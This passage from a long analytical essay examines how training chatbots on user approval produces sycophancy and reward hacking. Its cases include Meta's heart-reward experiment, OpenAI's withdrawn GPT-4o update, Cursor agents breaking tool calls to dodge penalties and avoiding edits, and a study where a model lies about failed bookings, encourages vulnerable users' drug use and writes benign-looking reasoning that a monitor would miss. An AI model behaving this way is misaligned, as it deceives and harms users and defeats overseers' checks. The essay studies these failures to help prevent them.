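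Developers can respond by optimising less, for example by keeping the weight on approval small, penalising large changes or stopping early. After version 12 failed, Meta decided to keep reward-model win rates below 65%, ideally at 60%, and engagement rose again in the next three versions. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, which suggests that the method can work well even if it tends to exploit errors in the reward model.

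But Meta's 65% ceiling protects against errors in the reward model, and Meta judged success by engagement. If people sometimes engage more with a chatbot that is bad for them, a careful developer will still move toward such a chatbot, only more slowly. The ceiling is also based largely on one failure, so other products may need a different limit.

### What release tests can miss

Most offline tests put each question to a model with no memory of earlier conversations, but many users talk to a chatbot that draws on their history or a stored profile. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) examines how much this matters. The researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, who pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and copied back the answers. The researchers compared these with repeated answers from the same models without any user history.

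Users' accounts gave more varied answers than the models without history to all nine requests for recommendations. When asked for five companies, the models without history included Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% for users' accounts. On one medical exam question, users' accounts gave all four possible answers, including some that never appeared in the offline test.

Thirteen prompts is a small sample, and the researchers chose four benchmark questions on which the models already varied. The consumer apps may also differ from the offline versions in other ways, such as their system prompts. A second experiment avoids that problem by adding either past WildChat conversations or an invented user profile to otherwise identical tests. Across 514 exam questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower with every simulated user than in any of its ordinary runs. The spread between simulated users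 was similar to the 3.7-point gap between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard.

When a model learns from its users, the tests and the feedback can therefore concern different behaviour. A checkpoint might answer a single question candidly in a release test, but flatter a user whose history suggests that they like praise. The ratings would be of the flattering response.

Tests can improve, however. Jain describes a private benchmark that Cursor builds from its engineers' real coding sessions and refreshes every few months. Its rankings match the company's live measurements more closely than those of public benchmarks do. GitHub tried nearly thirty candidates for its edit-prediction model over one summer and found none good enough to replace the existing one. Meta's failed version won 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations but only 43.7% on conversations from internal testing,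 a split that the company now treats as a warning sign.

So the claim that tests miss mismatch is too strong as a general rule. It is most convincing when the final test also measures approval. For example, before OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update, users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model, so the test did not expose the problem.

### GitHub Copilot as a test case

As GitHub recognised, maximising Copilot's acceptance rate could favour many short, simple suggestions, mostly because a longer suggestion has more chances to contain a mistake. Suppose each line of a five-line suggestion has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, and a programmer accepts only if every line is right. The programmer would accept the first line alone 90% of the time, but the full suggestion only 59%. The full suggestion would still yield about three accepted lines on average,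 compared with 0.9 for the first line alone.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, tested whether a model trained on acceptances would learn this preference. They used data from 535 Microsoft programmers to train a model to predict whether someone would accept a suggestion. They then took correct solutions to 164 Python problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and picked the version that the model predicted a programmer was most likely to accept.

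The model showed no clear preference for short versions when given only the problem description, but it often favored them when also given the first lines of the solution. For more than 60 problems, its top choice came from the first fifth of the solution, and for at least 40 it was a single token. The way Copilot selects suggestions may explain part of this, because the model was trained only on suggestions that Copilot had shown. The experiment also ranked suggestions without training a language model to write them, so it demonstrates the incentive but not how far training would move a language model in that direction.

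The same researchers offer a better definition of a useful suggestion, which is one that saves time. Suppose writing some code takes 30 seconds, checking a suggestion takes 5, and fixing an accepted one takes 10. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion takes on average

5 + 10p + 30(1 − p) = 35 − 20p seconds

This is less than 30 seconds only if p is above 25%, which happens to be the threshold in Cursor's simplified reward for Tab. The threshold would be higher for code that is harder to check. The log doesn't record what a programmer is doing between key presses. The researchers' best prediction explained only 13% of the variation in checking time, so they used acceptance instead.

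GitHub's solution was to add more measures. Besides tracking retained text, it runs suggestions against automatic tests, has a language model grade them and collects opinions from its own programmers. One new completion model raised the acceptance rate by 12% and the number of accepted and retained characters by 20%. If the number of suggestions stayed the same, each accepted suggestion added about 7% more retained text on average, so the improvement didn't come from making suggestions shorter.

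Counting retained characters also rewards long, pointless comments that nobody deletes, so GitHub penalises unnecessary comments during training.

GitHub's releases of its edit-prediction model show why one number isn't enough. The first three columns below show the change from the model then in use, as measured in each A/B test. The last column is the product of the changes in how often suggestions appeared and how often programmers accepted them.

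| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions hidden by users | Implied accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

November was the best release and April the worst by acceptance rate, but the order is reversed when releases are ranked by the number of accepted suggestions. Programmers had complained about too many interruptions before the May release, so showing fewer suggestions may well have been right. But others had asked for a more assertive model, and neither measure shows how many useful edits are worth one interruption.

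Copilot supports the first two premises better than the third. GitHub noticed the problem and found other evidence to check against, because it is possible to measure whether code passes its tests and whether programmers keep it. A chatbot's developer has no equivalent record of what happened to people who took the chatbot's advice.

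## What happened when user approval entered the reward at Meta and OpenAI

In 2025, Meta and OpenAI each trained a chatbot partly on its users' approval. Meta ran a controlled experiment that varied only how much approval counted, so approval's effect on the model is fairly clear. OpenAI added approval to a product update along with several other changes, released the model to everyone, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

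### Why Meta chose hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to attach a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. Before training on hearts, Han and colleagues checked whether people who gave them were more likely to keep using the product. They looked at how new users reacted on their first day and whether those users were still active in the second week, controlling for factors such as the number of prompts sent. When the share of responses with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

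These are only correlations, and they may reflect differences between users more than differences between responses. Someone who enjoys talking to an AI will probably give more hearts and also come back more often. A model that gets more hearts from the same users wouldn't necessarily retain them any longer.

The researchers built their reward model from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Each training example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest response, and a label for whether the user had left a heart. Responses with hearts were so rare that the team oversampled them to make up 10% of the million examples. Every response without a heart counted as a negative example, even though most people who like a response don't press anything. Still, when the team compared pairs of new responses, one with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the one with the heart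 higher 85% of the time.

The score also predicted how whole models would affect the number of hearts users gave. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average score for responses to the same 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta had tested each version on users. Han and colleagues therefore suggest using the score to block releases that would earn fewer hearts, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

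But nobody had trained those ten versions to earn hearts. A reward model can predict reactions to ordinary responses well and still fail once a policy is trained to maximize its score. Even perfect predictions of hearts wouldn't necessarily predict other outcomes, such as return visits, which Han and colleagues warn are much harder to predict.

### Three weights on approval

For the main experiment, the team trained three copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model: a baseline, a "moderate" copy and an "aggressive" copy. All three kept the reward weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. At each step, the model wrote four responses to a prompt and learned from the one that scored highest, and the training included a KL penalty.

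| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average predicted-heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Hearts from live users, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

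Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate model and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages are hard to interpret, because a reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would not change its rankings, but it would reduce the 16% fall to about 2%.

The difference in scores is more informative. In the standard formula for such reward models, a gap of d between two responses means annotators would prefer the higher-scoring one with probability σ(d), where σ is the logistic function. If the published scores are on that scale, the aggressive model's loss of 0.25 means annotators would prefer a typical baseline response about 56% of the time, compared with 52% for the moderate model. The aggressive model was noticeably less helpful, but still useful. The paper's introduction describes a 28% increase in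 hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which seems too generous to the aggressive model, the one that achieved that increase.

The reason helpfulness fell is unclear, because the researchers found that it was positively correlated with heart scores. They attribute the drop to a limited training budget. Each goal had its own prompts, so giving more weight to hearts left less for the other goals. Helpfulness's share of the total weight fell from 70% in the baseline to 54% in the aggressive model. Another possibility is that the two goals conflict because annotators consider some of the responses that earn hearts unhelpful.

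The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A fourth model, trained with a weight of 0.3 on a harmless, unrelated goal, could have done so. If its helpfulness had fallen just as far, the budget would explain the loss, and longer training might recover it, though longer training wouldn't remove a conflict.

Safety got slightly worse too. Violations rose by about an eighth in both models trained on hearts, even though one gave hearts three times the weight (0.3 rather than 0.1), and the paper gives no margins of error for these rates. The increase does have a plausible cause, which is that people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request, so the reward model learned to score refusals low even when refusing was right. Filtering out such examples with a safety classifier barely helped, so the team left them in and relied on the separate safety reward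 to compensate.

### From 1,000 hearts to 1,280

Meta then assigned users at random to one of the three models, each of which answered at least a million prompts. At the baseline rate of 0.100%, a million responses receive 1,000 hearts. The moderate model received about 1,097 per million and the aggressive model 1,280. The aggressive model's 28% increase amounts to one additional heart for roughly every 3,600 responses.

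Han and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 187 to 374 extra hearts per million for the aggressive model and 7 to 187 for the moderate one. Their significance test treats every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned users to models, and one user can send many prompts. If one group happened to get a few more users who give hearts freely, its total would rise by more than the test allows for.

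The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of prompts per user and ρ is the correlation between reactions from the same user. With 20 prompts per user and a correlation of just 0.01 (both invented numbers), the variance rises by 19%. The moderate model's 9.7% result stops being statistically significant once the variance rises by about 17%, so it could be chance. The aggressive model's 28% result would stay significant unless the variance were nine times larger, so it is probably real.

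Even a real increase in hearts may matter little to Meta's business. If hearts did cause people to stay, at the rate implied by the earlier correlation, an increase of 0.028 percentage points would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%. How the model learned to get the hearts is more important.

### Cheerful answers and early goodbyes

The model mostly learned to sound more cheerful. It used more exclamation marks, while the length of its responses changed by 2% at most. When a user thanked it, for example, a high-scoring reply wished them a day "filled with joy, love, and positivity". Heart reactions increased most in role play, relationship support and casual chat.

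The model also learned to say goodbye. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The pleasant conversation presumably produced both the goodbye and the heart. But the reward model learned only that the two go together, so the policy could raise its score by saying goodbye at any point. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, a user typed gibberish several times and the aggressive model said goodbye in nearly every reply.

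Han and colleagues treat this as reward hacking and say that it was visible only in the aggressive model. But the share of messages containing "bye" had already nearly tripled in the moderate model, at a weight of 0.1, and both models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The moderate model's habit wasn't repetitive enough to stand out to someone reading the transcripts.

Goodbyes can explain only a small part of the gain in hearts. The aggressive model used "bye" in an extra 2.1% of its messages, so even if each additional "bye" doubled a message's chance of getting a heart, total hearts would rise by only about 2%. The other 26 percentage points must have come from something else, and the change in tone is the obvious candidate. A developer could therefore ban unnecessary goodbyes and keep nearly all of the increase, along with whatever else the model had learned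 about winning hearts.

When the reward simply adds predicted hearts to the helpfulness score, enough predicted hearts can make up for an unhelpful answer. As a more general fix for future work, the researchers suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a response also has a high helpfulness score. A goodbye would then earn credit when the user is leaving but not when they have just said hello.

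The reward model was also bad at telling factual responses from false ones, even though users did give hearts to factual answers they believed were correct. Han and colleagues concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone or style. They don't report factual accuracy for the three trained models, so it's unclear whether training on hearts made the chatbot less accurate or just didn't improve its accuracy.

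### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

OpenAI released its update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users quickly complained that the model was calling them geniuses and praising bad ideas. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it answered that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

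Besides the new reward based on thumbs ratings, the update included other changes, including some involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments separately before combining them into one model. Each change in this update had looked beneficial on its own.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives the fullest account of what happened next. It reports that engineers created many candidate versions, kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and tested those on samples of users. A version that staff called HH stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily, which had become an important measure of success at the company.

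| Check | What it showed | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good results, including on behaviour | OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | HH was among the top-scoring candidates | They focused mainly on harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on expert testing | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off | Several worried more about tone and style |
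| A/B test | Users liked HH and returned more often | It couldn't show whether they liked being flattered |

The two accounts differ on how much the testers noticed. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss that problem. A member of the team said HH had felt off, and the article describes it as too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but if the employees are right, the company had a fairly specific warning.

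OpenAI agrees that it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the metrics. It launched the model because the users who tried it had liked it, and it now calls this the wrong decision.

The A/B test deserved less weight than it got, because it partly measured the thumbs ratings that OpenAI had already trained the model to earn. Good results confirmed that the training had worked, but they couldn't show that user approval was a good training target.

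It is less clear why the full release exposed the problem so fast when the A/B test hadn't. One likely reason is that an A/B test averages many private reactions, so a minority who strongly dislike a model can have little effect on the result. After the release, those people posted their conversations publicly. By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI had decided to go back to a version from late March, which staff called GG.

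### Did the thumbs reward cause the flattery?

OpenAI has established that it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that the finished model was sycophantic, and that its release tests didn't measure sycophancy. It offers only an "early assessment" of the cause, which is that the combined changes weakened the reward that had limited sycophancy. It also says user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

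Other accounts put more of the blame on user approval. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement after the withdrawal, says OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that internal teams concluded the cause was giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs reward in the April update. It would have to train the update again without that reward and compare the two models. Meta could attribute changes to hearts because its three models were otherwise trained identically.

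GG makes it less likely that the thumbs reward fully explains the flattery. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. If OpenAI introduced the thumbs reward in April, it can't have caused the flattery in March. However, in its first statement OpenAI described using thumbs ratings to shape its models as a normal practice, so user approval may have had some influence earlier in another form.

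The problem may not have a single cause. Suppose a candid answer has a total reward 0.10 higher than an agreeable one, and the thumbs reward and some other change each reduce that lead by 0.06. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, so both pass when OpenAI tests them separately. Together, they put the agreeable answer ahead by 0.02. Removing either one would have prevented the problem, so both caused it.

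The thumbs reward probably contributed, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how much. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, and Meta's experiment shows how readily a model learns what users reward.

### Which conflicts were visible before release

Meta could see a trade-off offline because it scored helpfulness and safety separately from predicted hearts, and those scores fell as predicted hearts rose. HH generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, so the only warning before launch came from people who had talked to it.

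Meta's tests might not have caught HH. None of the measures Han and colleagues report checks whether a model agrees with false beliefs or encourages bad decisions. Their helpfulness score comes from annotators, who may also like agreeable answers. HH would presumably have done well on a check of predicted hearts, since that check is meant to reject models that users would like less.

The goodbyes didn't show up as a separate failing score at Meta either. The researchers found them by reading responses and counting how often one word appeared. The habit is easy to recognise once someone looks, because a chatbot that says goodbye in reply to a greeting is plainly malfunctioning. Flattery is much harder to spot, because a reader who doesn't know a business plan, for example, can't tell whether praise for it is deserved.

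At both companies, the approval measures improved as intended. Someone who looked only at hearts would have chosen Meta's aggressive model, and someone who looked only at the A/B test would have chosen OpenAI's HH.

### OpenAI's reforms and the pressure that remained

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release. It said it would do so even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to:

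- add tests for sycophancy to its release process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- let some users try models early and comment on them;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

OpenAI's sycophancy tests were overdue. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was already working on some, but that its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

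OpenAI said it would revise how it uses user feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it didn't promise to stop training on that feedback. The change should help with answers that people regret the next day. It would help less with users who keep enjoying the flattery, and long-term satisfaction is much harder to measure than a thumbs-up.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Stanford psychiatrists working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. But some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend.

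In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. So OpenAI still had a strong commercial reason to prefer a chatbot like HH, even though its release process had changed. OpenAI also began letting customers choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly". People who dislike flattery can therefore avoid it, but those most susceptible to it may choose the friendly version.

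OpenAI later tested more of the behaviour that went wrong in April. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated conversations in which a difficult user shows signs of emotional reliance or a mental health problem, and every reply has to comply with policy. GPT-6 Astra did better on these tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The company also tests factual accuracy on conversations in which earlier users flagged a mistake. This seems safer than putting the feedback in the reward, because the complaints are used to help choose test questions and don't directly train the model to please users. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors on these conversations than GPT-5.6 Sol.

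### How sycophantic are language models in 2026?

How sycophantic a model appears depends heavily on the test. Older tests typically check whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) finds that recent models, including OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-nano, have sycophancy scores close to zero on these tests, and interprets this as a sign that the tests have become too easy. On a benchmark of social sycophancy, meaning excessive protection of the user's self-image, Claude Haiku 4.5 validated users in 80% of its answers to open-ended questions, compared with 30% for people. That test used only ten prompts, so the exact figures mean little, but a model can clearly pass the older kind of test and still be sycophantic.

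*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) measured how often 17 models reversed their stance on a topic. OpenAI's GPT models did so 12% of the time, Google's Gemini models 11%, and Mistral's models 40%. More capable models generally reversed less often. The 12% is for OpenAI's models as a group, including older ones such as GPT-4.1-mini, not for its latest model alone.

But holding firm isn't enough, because a model can stop flattering people by becoming cold. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) score flattery and coldness separately. One score covers whether the model keeps to the evidence and gives only deserved praise. The other covers whether it acknowledges what the user has said about their feelings and circumstances, without exaggerating. If a manager is angry about a missed deadline and insists that a colleague caused it deliberately, a good answer recognises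 the anger and also says that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight widely used models on 500 such scenarios. In each, a simulated user sent five messages, adapting to the model's replies and often pushing back, and the models tended to give way. Telling them to prioritise accuracy reduced the sycophancy but made them colder and more dismissive. Where possible, the researchers chose scenarios that another model had failed, so failure rates will be higher than in everyday use. Still, the trade-off between sycophancy and warmth resembles what happened when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and users complained that their friend had gone.

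In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning. On average, the models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in the researchers' experiment, and there was no upward trend over time. So the industry doesn't seem to be moving steadily towards flattery, though it hasn't eliminated it.

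Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment suggests that making a chatbot more sycophantic does not always increase user approval. They gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Some participants discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, which offered 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Others talked to a version instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

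This seems to contradict both the A/B test of HH and the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people preferred a chatbot that took their side. But Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disagreement, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one. Approval may rise with agreement up to a point and then fall. If so, training on ratings would push a model towards that point and no further. The model could still be more agreeable than is good for users, and approval may peak at a higher level of agreement in intimate conversations than in conversations about investments.

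Sycophantic advice didn't push people further towards their initial leanings in this experiment. Compared with having no chatbot, talking to the ordinary chatbot brought the choices of participants with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the choices would move further apart. The more sycophantic version weakened this convergence but didn't reverse it. Conlon and Schwardmann think people partly discount the flattery and still learn something from the facts that come with it. People who used AI less than weekly moved less towards the other side, which may mean that less experienced users are worse at discounting flattery.

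## How models learn to exploit feedback, from logging errors to manipulation

A model can raise its reward without getting better at its task by exploiting how the developer records feedback. For example, if the training program discards certain failures, the model can learn to fail in that way. A model can also influence the person giving the feedback, perhaps by telling a customer that a failed booking went through. Engineers can usually fix a recording error once they find it, but that won't correct feedback from a customer who can't see what went wrong.

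Williams and colleagues use the term feedback gaming for winning good ratings by influencing or misleading the people who give them. They distinguish it from feedback tampering, in which a model changes what people want in a deeper and more lasting way. A model can game feedback without changing the user's preferences, because people sometimes reward answers that are bad for them.

### Why a model needs no intention to deceive

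*Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which studies agents that fix bugs in software projects, explains that training reinforces any behaviour that satisfies the reward, just as it would a real solution. Known hacks by such agents include deleting the tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, and making a program exit early while reporting success. Training can produce these hacks without any cunning on the model's part, though descriptions of these failures tend to suggest it. Jackson and colleagues, for example, write that Composer, Cursor's coding agent, "figured out" a trick and used it "deliberately".

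Models learn to exploit feedback through a process that resembles selection more than planning. A policy's responses vary by chance, and a few score well for reasons other than quality. The update makes those responses slightly more likely, so the next batch contains more of them, and after enough rounds the model produces them regularly. The model might also represent what it is doing as deception, but the behavior can develop whether or not it does.

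### Broken tool calls and clarifying questions at Cursor

Such an accident could raise the model's reward at many points in Composer's five-hour training loop. Software in the editor turns programmers' actions into signals, data pipelines carry the signals to the training system, and engineers' code converts them into rewards.

The loop seems to have improved the product. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues report that the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less, and latency fell by 10.3%. They don't give the starting values, the number of users or the margins of error, so it's hard to say how much these gains matter.

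Cursor also describes two hacks. The first involved tool calls, such as requests to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to produce broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so never received the negative reward.

Training can encourage a behavior that is excluded from its data. In a hypothetical example, a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and valid attempts at some hard type of task succeed 20% of the time. A valid attempt then earns −0.6 on average, so training makes valid attempts less likely there. Since the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1, other responses become more likely, including broken calls, which are never penalized because they are excluded from the data. On an easy task with a 90% success rate, a valid attempt earns +0.8 on average, and broken calls become rarer. The model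 ends up breaking its tool calls mainly where it would probably have failed, even if it has no information about the logging rule.

Cursor fixed this by counting broken tool calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1 and a valid attempt averages −0.6, making a valid attempt is again the better option.

In the other, subtler hack, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, so no single question looked like a fault. But a quirk in the reward function meant that the incentive to avoid edits never reversed, however rarely the model edited. Left alone, this drove the editing rate down steeply. The engineers caught the problem by monitoring that rate and changed the reward function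 to stabilise it, though they haven't published the new formula.

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, also receives zero reward when it makes no suggestion, but the engineers chose that value deliberately to discourage unwanted suggestions. With Composer, they had in effect set a reward value for asking questions without realizing it.

A metric like the share of edits that survive could even improve while this was happening. Suppose that out of 100 requests, 60 are safe and users keep 90% of the edits, while 40 are risky and users keep half. If the agent edits every time, 74 of its 100 edits survive. If it asks a question on half of the risky requests instead, 64 of its 80 edits survive. The survival rate rises from 74% to 80%, but users keep ten fewer edits. Nothing suggests that Cursor's 2.28% came about this way, but ruling it out would require counting the edits as well as measuring their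 survival rate.

### A chatbot trained to please simulated users

The main experiment on feedback gaming is older and used a much smaller model. In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model with 8 billion parameters, on feedback from simulated users. They generated about 130,000 opening situations across four settings. Another language model read each conversation and rated the response from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then updated the chatbot with KTO, the method for learning from single ratings. They repeated this process until the ratings stopped rising.

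| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft, and wants support for it | To encourage the user and leave out the consequences |
| Booking | The booking tool always fails, and the user can't see the error | To hide the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
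| Politics | The user asks a politically loaded question | To agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

Before training, the model's behaviour in these settings was almost entirely acceptable, apart from some of the advice conversations and a tendency to agree about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the algorithm found new behaviour only through random variation in the responses. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including larger ones up to the 27-billion-parameter version.

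Booking is the most instructive setting because the problem doesn't depend on users wanting something that is bad for them. Simulated users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot mentioned an error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to keep asking for travel details as if it had never tried to book. Sometimes it raised doubts about the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A real traveller might rate the conversation long before discovering at the airport that the booking didn't exist.

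The behavior also carried over to other settings. The model trained only to give advice lied consistently about bookings when the researchers tested it on booking tasks, although nobody had rewarded it for that.

### Targeting two users in a hundred

In the therapy setting, it's implausible that every user would reward the chatbot for encouraging them to steal or take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed users who would, whom they call gameable, with users who preferred sound advice. The chatbot saw notes about each user, much like a commercial chatbot's memory. The notes suggested that gameable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

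Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one example, from a model trained with 10% gameable users, a restaurant owner who had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier asked whether a small dose would get him through the week. The model told him to take the drug when the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, but suggested exercise and meditation when the notes gave the same history and described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

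The rate of harm towards gameable users hardly depended on how many of them there were. In a post about the paper, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of examples probably matters more than the percentage, since a model doesn't need 5% of its training data to be about Paris to learn about Paris. A product that collected a million ratings would have 20,000 from a 2% minority. Yet if the model behaved badly with everyone in that minority and no one else, an average across users would show a problem in only 2% of conversations.

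The model also learned to target gameable users when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the notes differed only in whether the user preferred red or blue. The model learned to target the users who preferred red faster than it had learned to target the gullible ones, possibly because a safety-trained model is more careful with someone described as gullible. When the opening messages gave no clue to the user's type, the model had to judge from the conversation and made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

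A model trained on ratings from paid annotators usually knows nothing about the particular person who will rate its answer, so it can exploit weaknesses that annotators share, but not those of one individual. A chatbot that has a memory and is trained on its own users' ratings has information about the individual user and is rewarded when that user rates it highly, so it could learn to exploit that person's weaknesses.

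### Safety data, AI judges and tests that missed the change

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent this. First, they mixed standard safety datasets, in which people had marked good and bad responses, into every round of training. Harm fell only a little, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total.

They also had GPT-4o-mini judge conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They gave the judge a plain instruction, a set of written principles or a five-point harm scale. In one version, they also trained the model against the rejected conversations. These filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly best, and they failed in two ways.

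In the therapy setting, the judge recognised most of the harmful conversations and eventually removed nearly all of them from the training data, but the model kept producing them. Among the borderline conversations that remained, users still gave better ratings to the slightly more encouraging ones. Suppose a neutral reply gets a 5, a mildly indulgent one gets a 6, and both pass the filter. Training on them makes the model more indulgent, and nothing in the data shows where it should stop. So a developer may need to check which behaviour the accepted examples favour as a group, as well as whether each one is acceptable.

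In the booking setting, the researchers let the judge see the failed tool calls and told it that hiding an error from the user was deceptive. The judge rejected false confirmations, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, and the judge missed this subtler behaviour. Discouraging bookings is arguably worse for a developer than falsely confirming them, because a customer with no ticket will eventually complain, while one who was persuaded not to book probably won't.

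Standard tests gave little warning. The researchers ran two sycophancy benchmarks, which check whether a model changes a quiz answer or its feedback on a piece of work to match the user's stated opinion, and a toxicity benchmark based on unfinished sentences. Most scores barely changed, and the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. Adding safety data improved the therapy model's benchmark scores but barely changed its behaviour with vulnerable users.

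The benchmark questions contained no notes about a trusting user, so they never triggered the learned behaviour. A commenter on the post suggested running the tests with each user's stored profile. Williams and colleagues replied that this would probably catch some but not all of the harm.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studies the problem more directly, through experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much participants' beliefs and behaviour change. It extends tests that Google reported for Gemini 3 Pro. Such a test could detect nudges that a toxicity score would miss, but a model that targets a few users might still pass if the participants didn't resemble those users.

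Reading the model's reasoning didn't help much either. Williams and colleagues prompted the trained therapy model to plan in a private scratchpad and question its own motives before answering. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme case, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. The model recommended it in 19 of 20 attempts, writing in one scratchpad that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right".

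A few scratchpads did mention exploiting the user's weaknesses. But a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer, so we can't tell from either kind of text whether it intended to manipulate anyone. The more practical problem for a developer is that a monitor looking for hostile plans would mostly have found expressions of concern. The researchers had rewarded only the model's answers and never trained it on its reasoning.

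### Did the simulated users make manipulation inevitable?

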